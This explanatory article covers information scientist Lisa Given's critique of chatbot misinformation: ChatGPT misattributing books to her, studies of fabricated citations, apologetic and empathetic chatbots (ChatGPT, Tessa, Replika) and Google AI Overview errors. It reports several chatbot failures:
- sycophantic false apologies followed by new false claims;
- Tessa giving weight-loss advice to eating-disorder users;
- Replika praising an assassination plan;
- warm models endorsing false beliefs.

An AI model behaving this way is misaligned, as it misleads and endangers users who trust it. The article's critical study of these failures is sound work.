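# Lisa Given on AI chatbot reliability, fabricated answers and misinformation

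## Given's 2023 test: ChatGPT credits her with other people's books

Lisa M. Given is an information scientist at RMIT University in Melbourne who studies human information behaviour, or how people look for, judge and use information. Her staff profile lists her as Professor of Information Sciences, director of the university's Social Change Enabling Impact Platform, and co-founder and director of its Centre for Human-AI Information Environments, a post she has held since 2024. She edits the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* and is lead author of the fifth edition of *Looking for Information* (2023), a textbook on how people engage with information.

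Since March 2023, Given has warned in articles and interviews that chatbots, programs that answer in conversation, state false information convincingly. Her concern is with chatbots that run on generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in existing material. In one of her earliest examples, she asked ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier, what she was best known for. It credited her with books that other people had written.

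### Why a fluent answer can be false

ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Developers train the model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a vast body of text and adjusting it whenever the prediction is off. To answer a question, the model computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step in this process looks up facts. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, describe it as prediction "without internal mechanisms for truth validation".

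The likeliest words are often true, since the training text contains many true sentences. Problems arise when the form of an answer is easy to predict but the content isn't, and bibliographic references are about the worst case. Every reference has surnames, a year, a title and a journal in a fixed order, so a model can reproduce the form perfectly, but nothing about a paper's subject determines who wrote it or which page it starts on. According to *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools*, the resulting references have a plausible journal, year and layout, and even experts struggle to pick them out by eye. False information that a chatbot makes up and presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, and Given uses the term too.

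Obscure subjects make this worse, but only up to a point. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models short questions about papers and artworks, some real but little known and others invented. The models tended to decline questions about the invented works and to give wrong answers about the little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that models guess about little-known works because the training text contains just enough about them to prompt an answer, whereas it contains no trace of invented titles. A professor with many publications and modest public fame is plausibly obscure in the same way as the little-known works.

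In *AI tools are generating convincing misinformation*, the Conversation article of 23 March 2023 that contains her test, Given distinguishes misinformation ("unintended inaccuracies") from disinformation ("material intended to deceive"). By these definitions, a chatbot's wrong answer about a professor's books is misinformation, and it remains so when a user repeats it in good faith. Scammers who imitate relatives' voices on WhatsApp, another of her examples, are spreading disinformation. She worries about both, and says she shares OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's fear that these models could be used for large-scale disinformation. Her own test concerns only misinformation, since nobody in it was trying to deceive anyone.

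### What ChatGPT got wrong

Given asked ChatGPT, "What is Lisa Given best known for?" She reports that the answer started well but then credited her with *The Digital Academic: Critical Perspectives on Digital Technologies in Higher Education*, a real book that she did not write, and *Digital Storytelling in Health and Social Policy*, which she did not write either. It also called her the editor of *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, a post she did not hold.

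Given questioned the answer, writing, "Hmm… I don't think Lisa Given wrote those books. Are you sure?", according to a caption in *AI tools are generating convincing misinformation*, Route Fifty's reprint of the article. ChatGPT apologized profusely, a chatbot habit that Given has come to treat as a risk in itself, and gave a new list of books she had not written and journals she had not edited. It named her and Paul Dourish as co-editors of *Information and Emotion*, but she had contributed a chapter and neither of them had edited the book. ChatGPT never mentioned *Looking for Information*, her most popular book.

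At least two of the titles, *The Digital Academic* and *Information and Emotion*, belong to real books. Much of the failure was misattribution, which means crediting a real work to someone who did not write or edit it. Misattribution is harder to catch than a fabricated citation, which refers to a work that does not exist. A search for a fabricated title turns up nothing, which warns the reader, but a search for *The Digital Academic* turns up a real book on a subject close to Given's own. A hurried reader will probably take that as confirmation without checking the names on the cover, which are the only sign of the error. The false credit is also plausible because someone who studies how people use technology could easily have written about digital academics.

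Automatic checks can also miss misattribution. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared tens of thousands of chatbot citations with three scholarly databases and scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 counted as confirmed, so a citation with a real title, the right year and entirely the wrong authors would pass. When ChatGPT credited Given with *The Digital Academic*, the citation could have passed this check if the year was right.

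Given ran a second experiment for the same article, using the image generator DALL-E 2. She first asked for a fluffy white cat, like her own, on a grey sofa. The cat's matted fur and cloudy eyes showed that the image was fake. She then asked for the same cat asleep on a hardwood floor, and thought the resulting image could mislead almost anyone.

The ChatGPT exchange is a single case, but Given knows what she has written, so the errors are not in doubt. It shows that a chatbot in wide public use in early 2023 could give a confident false account of a real person, and that a direct challenge did not fix it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Given put one question to one system, which her article identifies only as ChatGPT, and the same prompt can produce different text on another run. Her position was also unusual, because most people ask chatbots about things they don't already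 know and would have had no reason to doubt the answer where she did.

Given's test is also little evidence of how later models behave. Martin Monperrus, a researcher who has put a similar question about himself to a series of them, counted two false statements from GPT-5.1, OpenAI's model of November 2025. He counted none from GPT-5.2 a month later, and none from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Qwen3, a Chinese model, avoided errors by giving no biography, replying that there was no widely recognised figure by that name. These results concern only one person, so they don't guarantee that the models would be accurate about others.

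### How often chatbots get citations wrong now

Citations give a better measure than biographies because a researcher can collect many of them and check each one. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) reports such a count by six researchers at Deakin University in Victoria. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for six literature reviews on mental health. For major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, they requested both a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 academic citations. They then searched for every reference in Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases and, where those failed, in the relevant journal issue.

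Of the 176 citations, 35 (19.9%) did not exist. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45.4%) contained errors, most often in the DOI, the code that links to a paper online. The other 77, or 44% of the total, were accurate. One sentence in the paper's discussion swaps 64 and 77, giving 77 real citations with errors. The same mistake seems to have affected the abstract, which gives the share of all citations that were fabricated or inaccurate as "nearly two-thirds". The paper's own table implies 99 of 176, or 56%.

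The rate of fabrication varied widely by disorder, from 6% of citations for major depression, which has an enormous literature, to 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. In the specialised review of binge eating disorder, 11 of 24 citations were fabricated. This fits the idea that models fabricate more on topics with little training text. Of the real citations, 21 had the wrong author list, a milder form of what happened to Given. Of the 33 fabricated citations with a DOI, 21 linked to a real article on a different subject, so a working link was weak evidence that a citation was real.

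The study is small, with one model and one run per prompt, and it used plain prompts without document retrieval. Linardon cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. GPT-4o looks no better than GPT-4 on those figures, but the topics and tasks differed.

Newer models still invent many references when they have to work from memory. Naser's audit covered ten models without search, many of them small and cheap. The share of citations that could not be traced ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little high, because a follow-up search found that 8 of 75 supposedly fabricated citations were real. Newer models were not always better. Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, although GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi switched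 search off in three chatbots and asked for references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes, explicitly telling them not to make any up. Of 300 references, 28.3% did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

Few people now use a chatbot with search switched off, so those figures describe a weakness of the underlying model more than what most users experience. With search on, the program retrieves web pages and adds their text to the model's input. On the research questions in Fan and colleagues' test, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. They put questions from orthopaedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026, with search available,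 and about 7% of the 2,736 references it gave were fabricated. Only 49% were correct in every detail, and 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no mistakes. A single wrong digit counted as an error, but the named authors were wrong in 16% of references. Some author lists included people who had worked on related studies, which is close to what ChatGPT did with Given.

Chatbots also appear to invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, which suggests that they never existed. Agents that write long reports did worse as a group than chatbots that run a simple search. When Rao and colleagues gave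 three models a small program for testing links and let them revise their answers, dead links fell below 1% of citations for all three.

The most recent test is also the most favourable. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, put 61 patients' questions to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 and asked for references after each answer. None of the 228 sources was fabricated. They had also found no fabrications in December 2024 with GPT-4o, the model that invented a fifth of its citations for the Deakin team six months later. The two tasks were very different. Ekenci and Altan asked common questions about a well-documented disease and got about five citations per answer, and the chatbot may have searched the web without being told to. The Deakin team asked for 20 or more academic papers at a time, some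 on narrow topics. The length of the list alone seems to matter. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on cardiology, no tool fabricated a reference in lists of up to ten, but ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten in longer lists, all after the eleventh entry.

An error rate for chatbots therefore means little unless the task is specified. Outright invention seems to have become uncommon for ordinary questions with search on, but to persist in long lists, in obscure fields and in answers generated without search.

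Chatbots that use search still cite real sources that don't support the claims attached to them. Fan and colleagues checked for this separately by having a judging program read the cited works in full. Even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims on research questions, and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's, went beyond what the source contained. They chose hard questions, half of them based on rarely cited papers, so everyday rates should be lower. Ekenci and Altan judged that 86.4% of the 2026 sources fully supported the claims attached to them, 11.0% partly supported them, and 2.6% did not. In one case, ChatGPT cited a comparison of two radiotherapy doses as evidence on whether to give radiotherapy at all. As with misattribution, checking that the source exists doesn't catch this kind of error, and finding it takes longer because someone has to read the source. In March 2023, Given was already advising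 readers to ask whether a chatbot presents its sources fairly, as well as whether they exist.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Given cites lawyers who relied on invented cases as proof that professionals are fooled too. Rao and colleagues describe an early instance, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York attorney was sanctioned for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up.

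In 2025, the English Divisional Court ruled in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* on two matters in which lawyers had used generative AI, or the court suspected that they had, and had given it false material without checking it. According to the International Bar Association's *UK judge warns lawyers about risks of AI use in court*, counsel in *Ayinde* relied on five cases that did not exist. She denied using generative AI and said she had made general internet searches, but she could not later identify a source for the cases. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, wrote that tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research".

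*Mata* supports Given's point better than *Ayinde* does, because the lawyer in *Ayinde* disputed where the cases came from. Lawyers in both failed to check the citations, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a lawyer who doesn't check was persuaded by the chatbot or was in a hurry. Invented cases are also easy to catch, because the other side looks them up and finds nothing. A real case that does not support what the brief claims is more likely to go unnoticed, and search has helped less in law than in other fields. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, without search, 33.5% of GPT-5.2's claims failed on either the reference or its content, and with search, 35.6% did. For Opus 4.5, the share fell from 44.8% without search to 33.0% with it.

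In *Blame the chatbot*, Neilson (2026) calls the misuse of generative AI a fixture of courtrooms in Australia, Given's own country, about a year after a Victorian lawyer became the country's first to be sanctioned for fake citations. The Law Society of Western Australia's *CFLP GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025) ranks Australia second to the United States in the number of reported cases involving generative AI. Self-represented litigants account for over 78% of the Australian cases, and lawyers, expert witnesses and others account for the rest.

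## Chatbots that apologise and sympathise: the study of ChatGPT, Tessa and Replika

Given argues that people believe chatbots' false answers largely because the bots sound polite or empathetic. In her March 2023 article for The Conversation, she wrote that AI tools "embed social conventions, including apologies, to gain users' trust". She added that developers of companion bots often aim for empathetic responses, which makes the bots seem particularly believable. An apology is normally a reason to trust the next answer more, because people usually apologise when they have seen their mistake and mean to do better. ChatGPT's apology to Given was no such reason, since it came with a second list of books she hadn't written.

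The main research behind this view is *I think I misspoke earlier. My bad!*, which Given wrote with Sarah Polkinghorne and Alexa Ridgway and published in the journal *New Media & Society* in 2025. They start from the claim that tools that appear to care can gain trust quickly, which gives them more power to misinform and deceive. They compare how three products imitate believable emotion: ChatGPT; Tessa, a chatbot from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA); and Replika, a companion app made by the company Luka. They also consider how developers' beliefs and intentions can cause social harm and bring developers into conflict with users. An interpretive study of three cases can explain how a chatbot's manners might win trust, but experiments are needed to measure the effect.

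### Feeling rules

The paper's central concept, feeling rules, comes from the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild's book *The Managed Heart* (1983). Feeling rules are the unwritten social rules about which emotions to show and when. Someone given an ugly jumper by an aunt knows to look pleased, and probably tries to feel grateful too. Most people notice such a rule mainly when somebody breaks it, for example by laughing at a funeral. Hochschild studied flight attendants, whose employer paid them to be warm to strangers. She distinguished surface acting, which is only displaying a feeling, from deep acting, which is trying to feel it.

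A chatbot can learn to display emotion from its training text, which is full of people apologising, consoling and thanking one another. Merete Monrad, who studies emotions at Aalborg University in Denmark, makes this point about chatbots' advice on anger. In *Feeling rules in artificial intelligence*, she describes the feeling rules in their answers as a condensed overview of the conventions of the English-speaking public online. She worries that chatbots might spread the norms of better-off people and quietly make the anger of disadvantaged groups seem illegitimate.

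Feeling rules also apply to the person receiving an apology, who is expected to accept it and move on. Continuing to press is a little rude. If users carry that habit over to chatbots, an apology could make them less inclined to check the next answer just when they have most reason to. This is a plausible reading of what Given and colleagues mean when they write that chatbots "exploit" feeling rules, though the chatbot need not intend to do so.

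### ChatGPT: apologies for anything

OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, and most of its users want information or a piece of writing. Its basic rule is to apologise when someone says it has made an error, but it can apologise even when there was no error.

In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger got ChatGPT to apologise for advising her to plant her radishes too late. It had given no such advice, but it still explained its reasoning for the bad advice. When she had it apologise for eating the plums in the icebox, it promised to bring replacements at 9 a.m. Microsoft's Copilot has behaved similarly. In October 2024, a user opened a conversation by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" before asking what the topic had been.

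Such an apology is no evidence that the chatbot has found a mistake. It isn't good evidence that there was one either, since a user who wrongly challenges a correct answer may get the same apology. The user still has to check both the original answer and the replacement.

### Tessa: a kind tone and dangerous advice

Tessa had a much narrower job, which was to take people through a body image programme meant to prevent eating disorders. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, designed it. Its replies were scripted. In spring 2023 NEDA announced that it would close its helpline, which staff and volunteers answered, and Tessa was among the resources that remained.

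At the end of May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice. It had suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, and that she weigh herself weekly. NEDA took Tessa offline. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had by then added generative AI to the chatbot's question-and-answer feature. Cass said its contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it.

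The advice was dangerous because of who was likely to be asking. Many diet leaflets contain the same numbers, and checking each statement against a reference work might have found nothing wrong, whereas ChatGPT's list of books was false. The advice also broke a feeling rule. A person who tells an eating disorders charity that they hate their body can expect concern, and a weight-loss plan violates that expectation however kindly it is worded.

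Tessa is weaker evidence that a chatbot's manners win trust. Users reached it through NEDA, a charity they had reason to rely on, so they may have trusted it more for NEDA's name than for its tone. The case is better evidence that what users get can differ from what developers intended. Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had intended a scripted programme, but Cass changed the software, and NEDA answered to the public for the result.

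### Replika: sympathy as the product

Users come to Replika for the emotional exchange. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Luka, the company behind Replika, had earlier built a chatbot from a dead friend's messages. Luka went on to offer companions that anyone could shape and talk to. In *Consequences of the Romantic Chatbot Replika*, a set of notes from a conference talk by Tony Liao and Liz Rodwell, Bruns (2023) describes the app as designed to steer users towards romantic and erotic conversations.

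A companion chatbot that follows the rules of friendship is supposed to be supportive, but this can go badly wrong if it lacks a friend's judgement about when to withhold support. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika companion that his purpose was to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle that Christmas Day, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

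In February 2023, Luka blocked erotic conversation in Replika, and many users reported that a companion they thought of as a partner had turned cold overnight. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. A person who suddenly withdraws affection is expected to explain why, but the companions couldn't, because the decision was Luka's.

Many users know they are talking to a program. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, people on Reddit describe embarrassment and anguish at having strong feelings for "just a bunch of code". Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that such products promise an intimacy that their design rules out, since the relationship can't be reciprocal. They blame emotionally manipulative design, which is a stronger charge than saying that a model picked up polite habits from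 its training text. *Robots in Disguise* (2026) similarly argues that the rush to bring language models into daily life has obscured how companies use people's social tendencies to increase engagement.

The distinction between an assistant and a companion is less firm than the study's choice of chatbots might suggest. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) compares heavy users of ChatGPT with heavy users of Replika and places the two roles on a continuum, and either product can serve as both. Muldoon and Parke also point to emerging evidence that people bring emotional matters to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

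### When politeness stops working

*I think I misspoke earlier. My bad!* mainly found that chatbots comply with basic feeling rules, but that this alone "may not sustain user interest", particularly once their failure to produce meaningful and accurate information "becomes intolerable". This qualifies the warning Given issued in 2023, because users can lose the trust they gained from a chatbot's politeness.

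Given's test fits this result better than it fits her original warning. She wrote of ChatGPT's first false list, "My trust in it ended there", and the profuse apology that followed did not restore it. But she could spot the errors, which most users could not, and people can't find an inaccuracy intolerable if they don't notice it. The two claims are compatible if a chatbot's manners preserve trust mainly when the user can't see its errors. The Tessa case also fits this explanation, since Maxwell knew from experience why the chatbot's advice was dangerous.

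How long users stay patient with a chatbot presumably also depends on what they want from it. Someone who asks for a citation has no use for a wrong one. A Replika user who wants company may tolerate many factual errors but leave at once when the companion's personality changes.

### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, like the one in a bank's recorded message to callers on hold. They contrast it with the weightiest kind, which the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Its twelve features include accepting responsibility, feeling appropriate emotions such as sorrow or guilt, and committing oneself to reform. Magnus and colleagues concede that this is an ideal and that a real apology may lack some of these features. The list therefore shows only that chatbots don't make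 the best apologies, and they need further arguments to show that chatbots make none.

One of those arguments concerns language. Apologising is an act, like passing a verdict, so it takes more than stating true facts about one's mistake. The speaker also needs first-person beliefs about being at fault. Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots produce the word "I" only because their training text is full of it, and that repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't give anyone such beliefs. The other argument is moral. Accepting an apology means treating the speaker as accountable and able to make a credible commitment to behave better, and in their view a chatbot is neither.

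Magnus and colleagues broadly accept that users can treat a chatbot's statements of fact as a useful pretence. Even if a chatbot can't literally assert anything, pretending that it does lets the user consider a claim about the world and decide whether to believe it. Pretending that it has apologised gives the user no such claim to consider and only adds to the fiction that the chatbot is a person.

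They allow an exception in an earlier version of the paper. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, and didn't apologise when it had made none, its apologies would carry information. The radish apology fails that test. A better-designed chatbot might pass it without having feelings, and the test is probably more useful than the question of feelings to someone deciding whether to believe the next answer. The claim that chatbots lack beliefs is also disputed. The philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, whom Magnus and colleagues cite, think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are at least somewhat belief-like.

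### Do manners make people believe wrong answers?

Research on apology partly supports Given's view. Magnus and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gu and colleagues whose title calls apologetic output a "mechanism of sustained consumer trust in AI chatbots after service failures". They also cite Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), whose work suggests that users prefer apologies with explanatory detail and some expression of empathy. That preference does not show that users will believe a false answer that follows an apology.

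The closest test of whether people believe wrong answers is *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), which examined the confidence and length of models' explanations. The researchers showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers any better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An assured, detailed answer may therefore mislead people even if it isn't warm.

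Warmth has a less consistent effect. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people use a chatbot that was either friendly or less so, and that either adapted to their opinions or didn't. Agreement raised trust in the less friendly chatbot but lowered it in the friendly one, apparently because friendliness and agreement together seemed inauthentic. Yet Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people trusted a model more when it took their side in personal conflicts, and became more convinced they were right. Those experiments, with 1,604 participants, dealt with judgements about behaviour, which often have no factually correct answer.

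Warmth can also make a chatbot's answers less reliable. Given's argument doesn't depend on this, but it adds to her concern. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to reply more warmly, then tested them on factual and medical questions, among others. They report that the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness.

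People do, however, discount sympathy they believe comes from a machine. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a person or AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. This counts against the simple claim that a chatbot's sympathy deceives its users. It leaves open whether people also discount the facts in a reply, since someone could find a chatbot's condolences hollow and still take its medical advice. Magnus and colleagues add that people may experience an apology differently in the middle of a conversation from how they judge it on reflection.

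The experiments support a narrower claim than Given's. Tone affects trust, and confident detail can make people more likely to believe wrong answers. The evidence that apologies do this is weaker, and friendliness sometimes backfires.

### From one user's trust to public harm

Given's concern extends beyond the individual user. In The Conversation, she describes AI as the latest development in a long history of people sharing misinformation. She says false material now spreads faster and on a larger scale, and more people have access to the technology. She notes that faking a photo or video no longer takes specialist skills or equipment. She also expected the risk to grow as Microsoft, Google and Adobe built AI tools into everyday programs such as Word, Gmail and Photoshop, where people already write the documents they send to others.

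A chatbot's manners mostly influence the person talking to it. If that user believes a polite chatbot and repeats its claim in an email, the colleague who reads the email sees no apology or sympathy and is trusting the user. The error is then harder to catch, because the colleague may not know that a chatbot was involved. Manners matter even less in deliberate disinformation. A scammer who clones a relative's voice relies on the victim's trust in the relative, not in the software.

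## AI answers in search and Google's chatbot for children

In May 2025, Google was preparing to open its chatbot, Gemini, to children under 13. In *Google is rolling out its Gemini AI chatbot to kids under 13*, Given (2025) called this risky, partly because she thought young children would struggle to tell a chatbot's output from search results. A search engine retrieves original material, such as news articles, for people to review, whereas generative AI composes a new response. Readers therefore have very different ways of checking the two, even when the answers are the same.

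### One homework question

A pupil might need to know when Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum. It opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of his death, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day.

A conventional search engine gives the pupil a ranked list of pages. *Google turns 25* (Sanderson, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) explains that Google built its ranking on counting the links between pages, and on matching the query with the text of each page and of the links pointing to it. The list might include the newspaper report, a travel blog that is vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gives both 1986 and 1987. The pupil has to do some work to settle the date, but can see that the pages disagree and who published them, and has a good reason to prefer a newspaper printed the day after the event.

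When a pupil asks for a date, a chatbot that answers from its language model alone gives just one, and nothing on the screen shows if it is wrong. The pupil can't look up which texts made "1987" more likely than "1986", and can only check the date by searching elsewhere. Given's advice on homework was to compare the chatbot's facts with reliable sources.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page, mix the two methods. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that when testers asked this question, the overview answered 1987 and linked to three pages. One was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit, with no opening date. The others were the vague travel blog and the Wikipedia page with both years. A pupil would have to open the links to learn that the date was in doubt,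 and still couldn't settle it from those pages.

Chatbots that search the web also mix the two methods. In RMIT's *Is the Google search dead?*, Mark Sanderson, a professor of information retrieval who has written with Given, says that AI tools often turn one question into several searches. The distinction Given drew between search engines and generative AI was therefore already blurred in 2025. It works better as a distinction between two steps, retrieving pages and composing text, and errors can occur in either.

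### The 2023 warning and the advice to eat rocks

For Google's 25th birthday, on 4 September 2023, Given, Sanderson, Julian Thomas and Kieran Hegarty predicted that reading a quick summary at the top of search results would become common. They worried that people would grow complacent and "blindly trust the generated outputs". They warned that misinformation would get worse if nobody corrected a faulty summary, or if someone paraphrased it again and left out the sources. They wrote that checking facts against original sources would remain as important as ever.

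Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon found one that recommended eating rocks. *Media Coverage & Commentary* lists an interview Given did on the subject with the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, on 24 May.

Google explained that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat and that hardly anyone had written seriously about it, a gap the company calls a "data void". The overview relied on one of the few pages on the question, a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza came from a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the system had misread the language of a page. Google also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake. It made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, limits on satire, and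 limits on user posts that could mislead.

If Google is right, the rock advice was a retrieval error rather than a fabrication. The overview repeated satire from a real page without indicating that it was satire. A reader who opened the page had a better chance of noticing, although its presence on a geology company's website probably made the satire harder to recognize.

### How good pages become wrong answers

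An AI overview can be wrong even when the search finds the right source. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the overview, there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but a Daily Mail headline about it appeared directly below. According to another overview, there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but the overview linked to the Hall of Fame's own website, which lists him.

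*Google Search* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, explains how such distortions arise. The model combines, compresses and paraphrases several pages, and it may mix in material from its training that the reader can't tell apart from the rest. As with chatbots' citations, a real link doesn't prove that the page supports the sentence beside it. Compression also favours points that many pages repeat, so it tends to omit dissenting studies and unresolved debates.

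AI answers are less reliable when a question has a false premise. When Common Sense Media's researchers asked about events that had not happened, AI Overviews rejected the premise only about half the time. AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot, did so about 80% of the time. Asked about a Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy, an overview described a unanimous decision, named a defendant and summarised the holdings, but no such ruling existed. That example is hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 statement that AI Overviews generally don't make things up because they show only information that top web results back up.

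The wording of a query can also affect the answer. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared January 2026 results for neutral searches with results for searches worded as a believer might word them. Most overviews debunked the theories, though only briefly. But 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities, an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists describe as a surveillance plot, presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The conventional results for the believers' searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories.

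People can deliberately plant errors in AI search answers. Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post ranking himself first among tech journalists at a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up. A day later, Google put him at the top of its answer and cited the championship. In Given's terms, a user who repeats such an overview in good faith turns disinformation into misinformation. Google replied that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't actually do.

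### How often AI Overviews are wrong

The best-known accuracy figure comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested the overviews at the request of The New York Times. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. A program typed them into Google and captured the overviews, and OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each one with the known answer. One of Oumi's own models then checked whether the linked text supported every claim. People reviewed samples of both models' results by hand, though one sample had only 25 overviews.

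The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the hardest questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Of the 1,609 February overviews that Oumi could assess together with their sources, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

In 1,000 overviews on questions like these, about 90 would be wrong and another 520 would be right but include something the links don't support. The number of wrong answers per 1,000 searches is lower, because not every search produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of 55,393 queries, found overviews on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. If 9% of those overviews were wrong, 1,000 questions would produce about 58 wrong overviews. The estimate in The Star of tens of millions of wrong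 answers an hour is much less reliable, because it applies an error rate from difficult trivia to everything people type into Google.

Google objects that the benchmark is old and full of errors, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. The last objection is the strongest. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI kept only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so they are probably harder than average. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about everyday use was "somewhat valid", but that outside evaluations are crucial for avoiding conflicts of interest. Errors in the benchmark seem to matter less. Webb reports that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on a fact-checked version that Google prefers.

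Common Sense Media got a similar figure with different questions. AI Overviews were right 85% to 90% of the time on stable facts such as current officeholders and sports records, but both of Google's AI search features were fully accurate on only about 75% of questions about news from the previous few days. On history questions, 43% of repeated, identical queries produced materially different responses, so a teacher who tests a question before setting it as homework can't know what answers the class will see.

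Oumi's figures for how often sources supported claims are less certain than its accuracy figure. It counted about a third of individual claims as unsupported, whereas *Measuring Google AI Overviews* put the share at 11.0% of 98,020 claims. The gap may be partly because Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to. Webb concedes that Gemini may have used other text from the same pages.

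The Star reported that the share of correct answers with unsupported claims rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. According to Webb's breakdown, those figures come from a small sample of 158 questions, and they appear to be shares of all the overviews, right or wrong. Among correct answers alone, the share works out to about 42% for Gemini 2 and 60% for Gemini 3.

The harm from these errors depends on whether people check the answers. Google asks them to in fine print under its overviews, but Kasianenko and colleagues say that users are now likely to stop reading after the summary. Ortiz describes an experiment by Sap in which people saw only the opening words of an answer to a trivia question. Nearly 90% trusted the answer when the opening sounded certain, and about 90% chose to look it up themselves when the opening sounded unsure. Common Sense Media found that Google's features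 present right and wrong answers with the same confidence, so readers rarely get that cue to check. This supports the 2023 warning about complacency. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reports that a Munich court held Google responsible for false statements in its overviews, although the company argued that it warns users and that they can check for themselves.

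### Given's case against Gemini for under-13s

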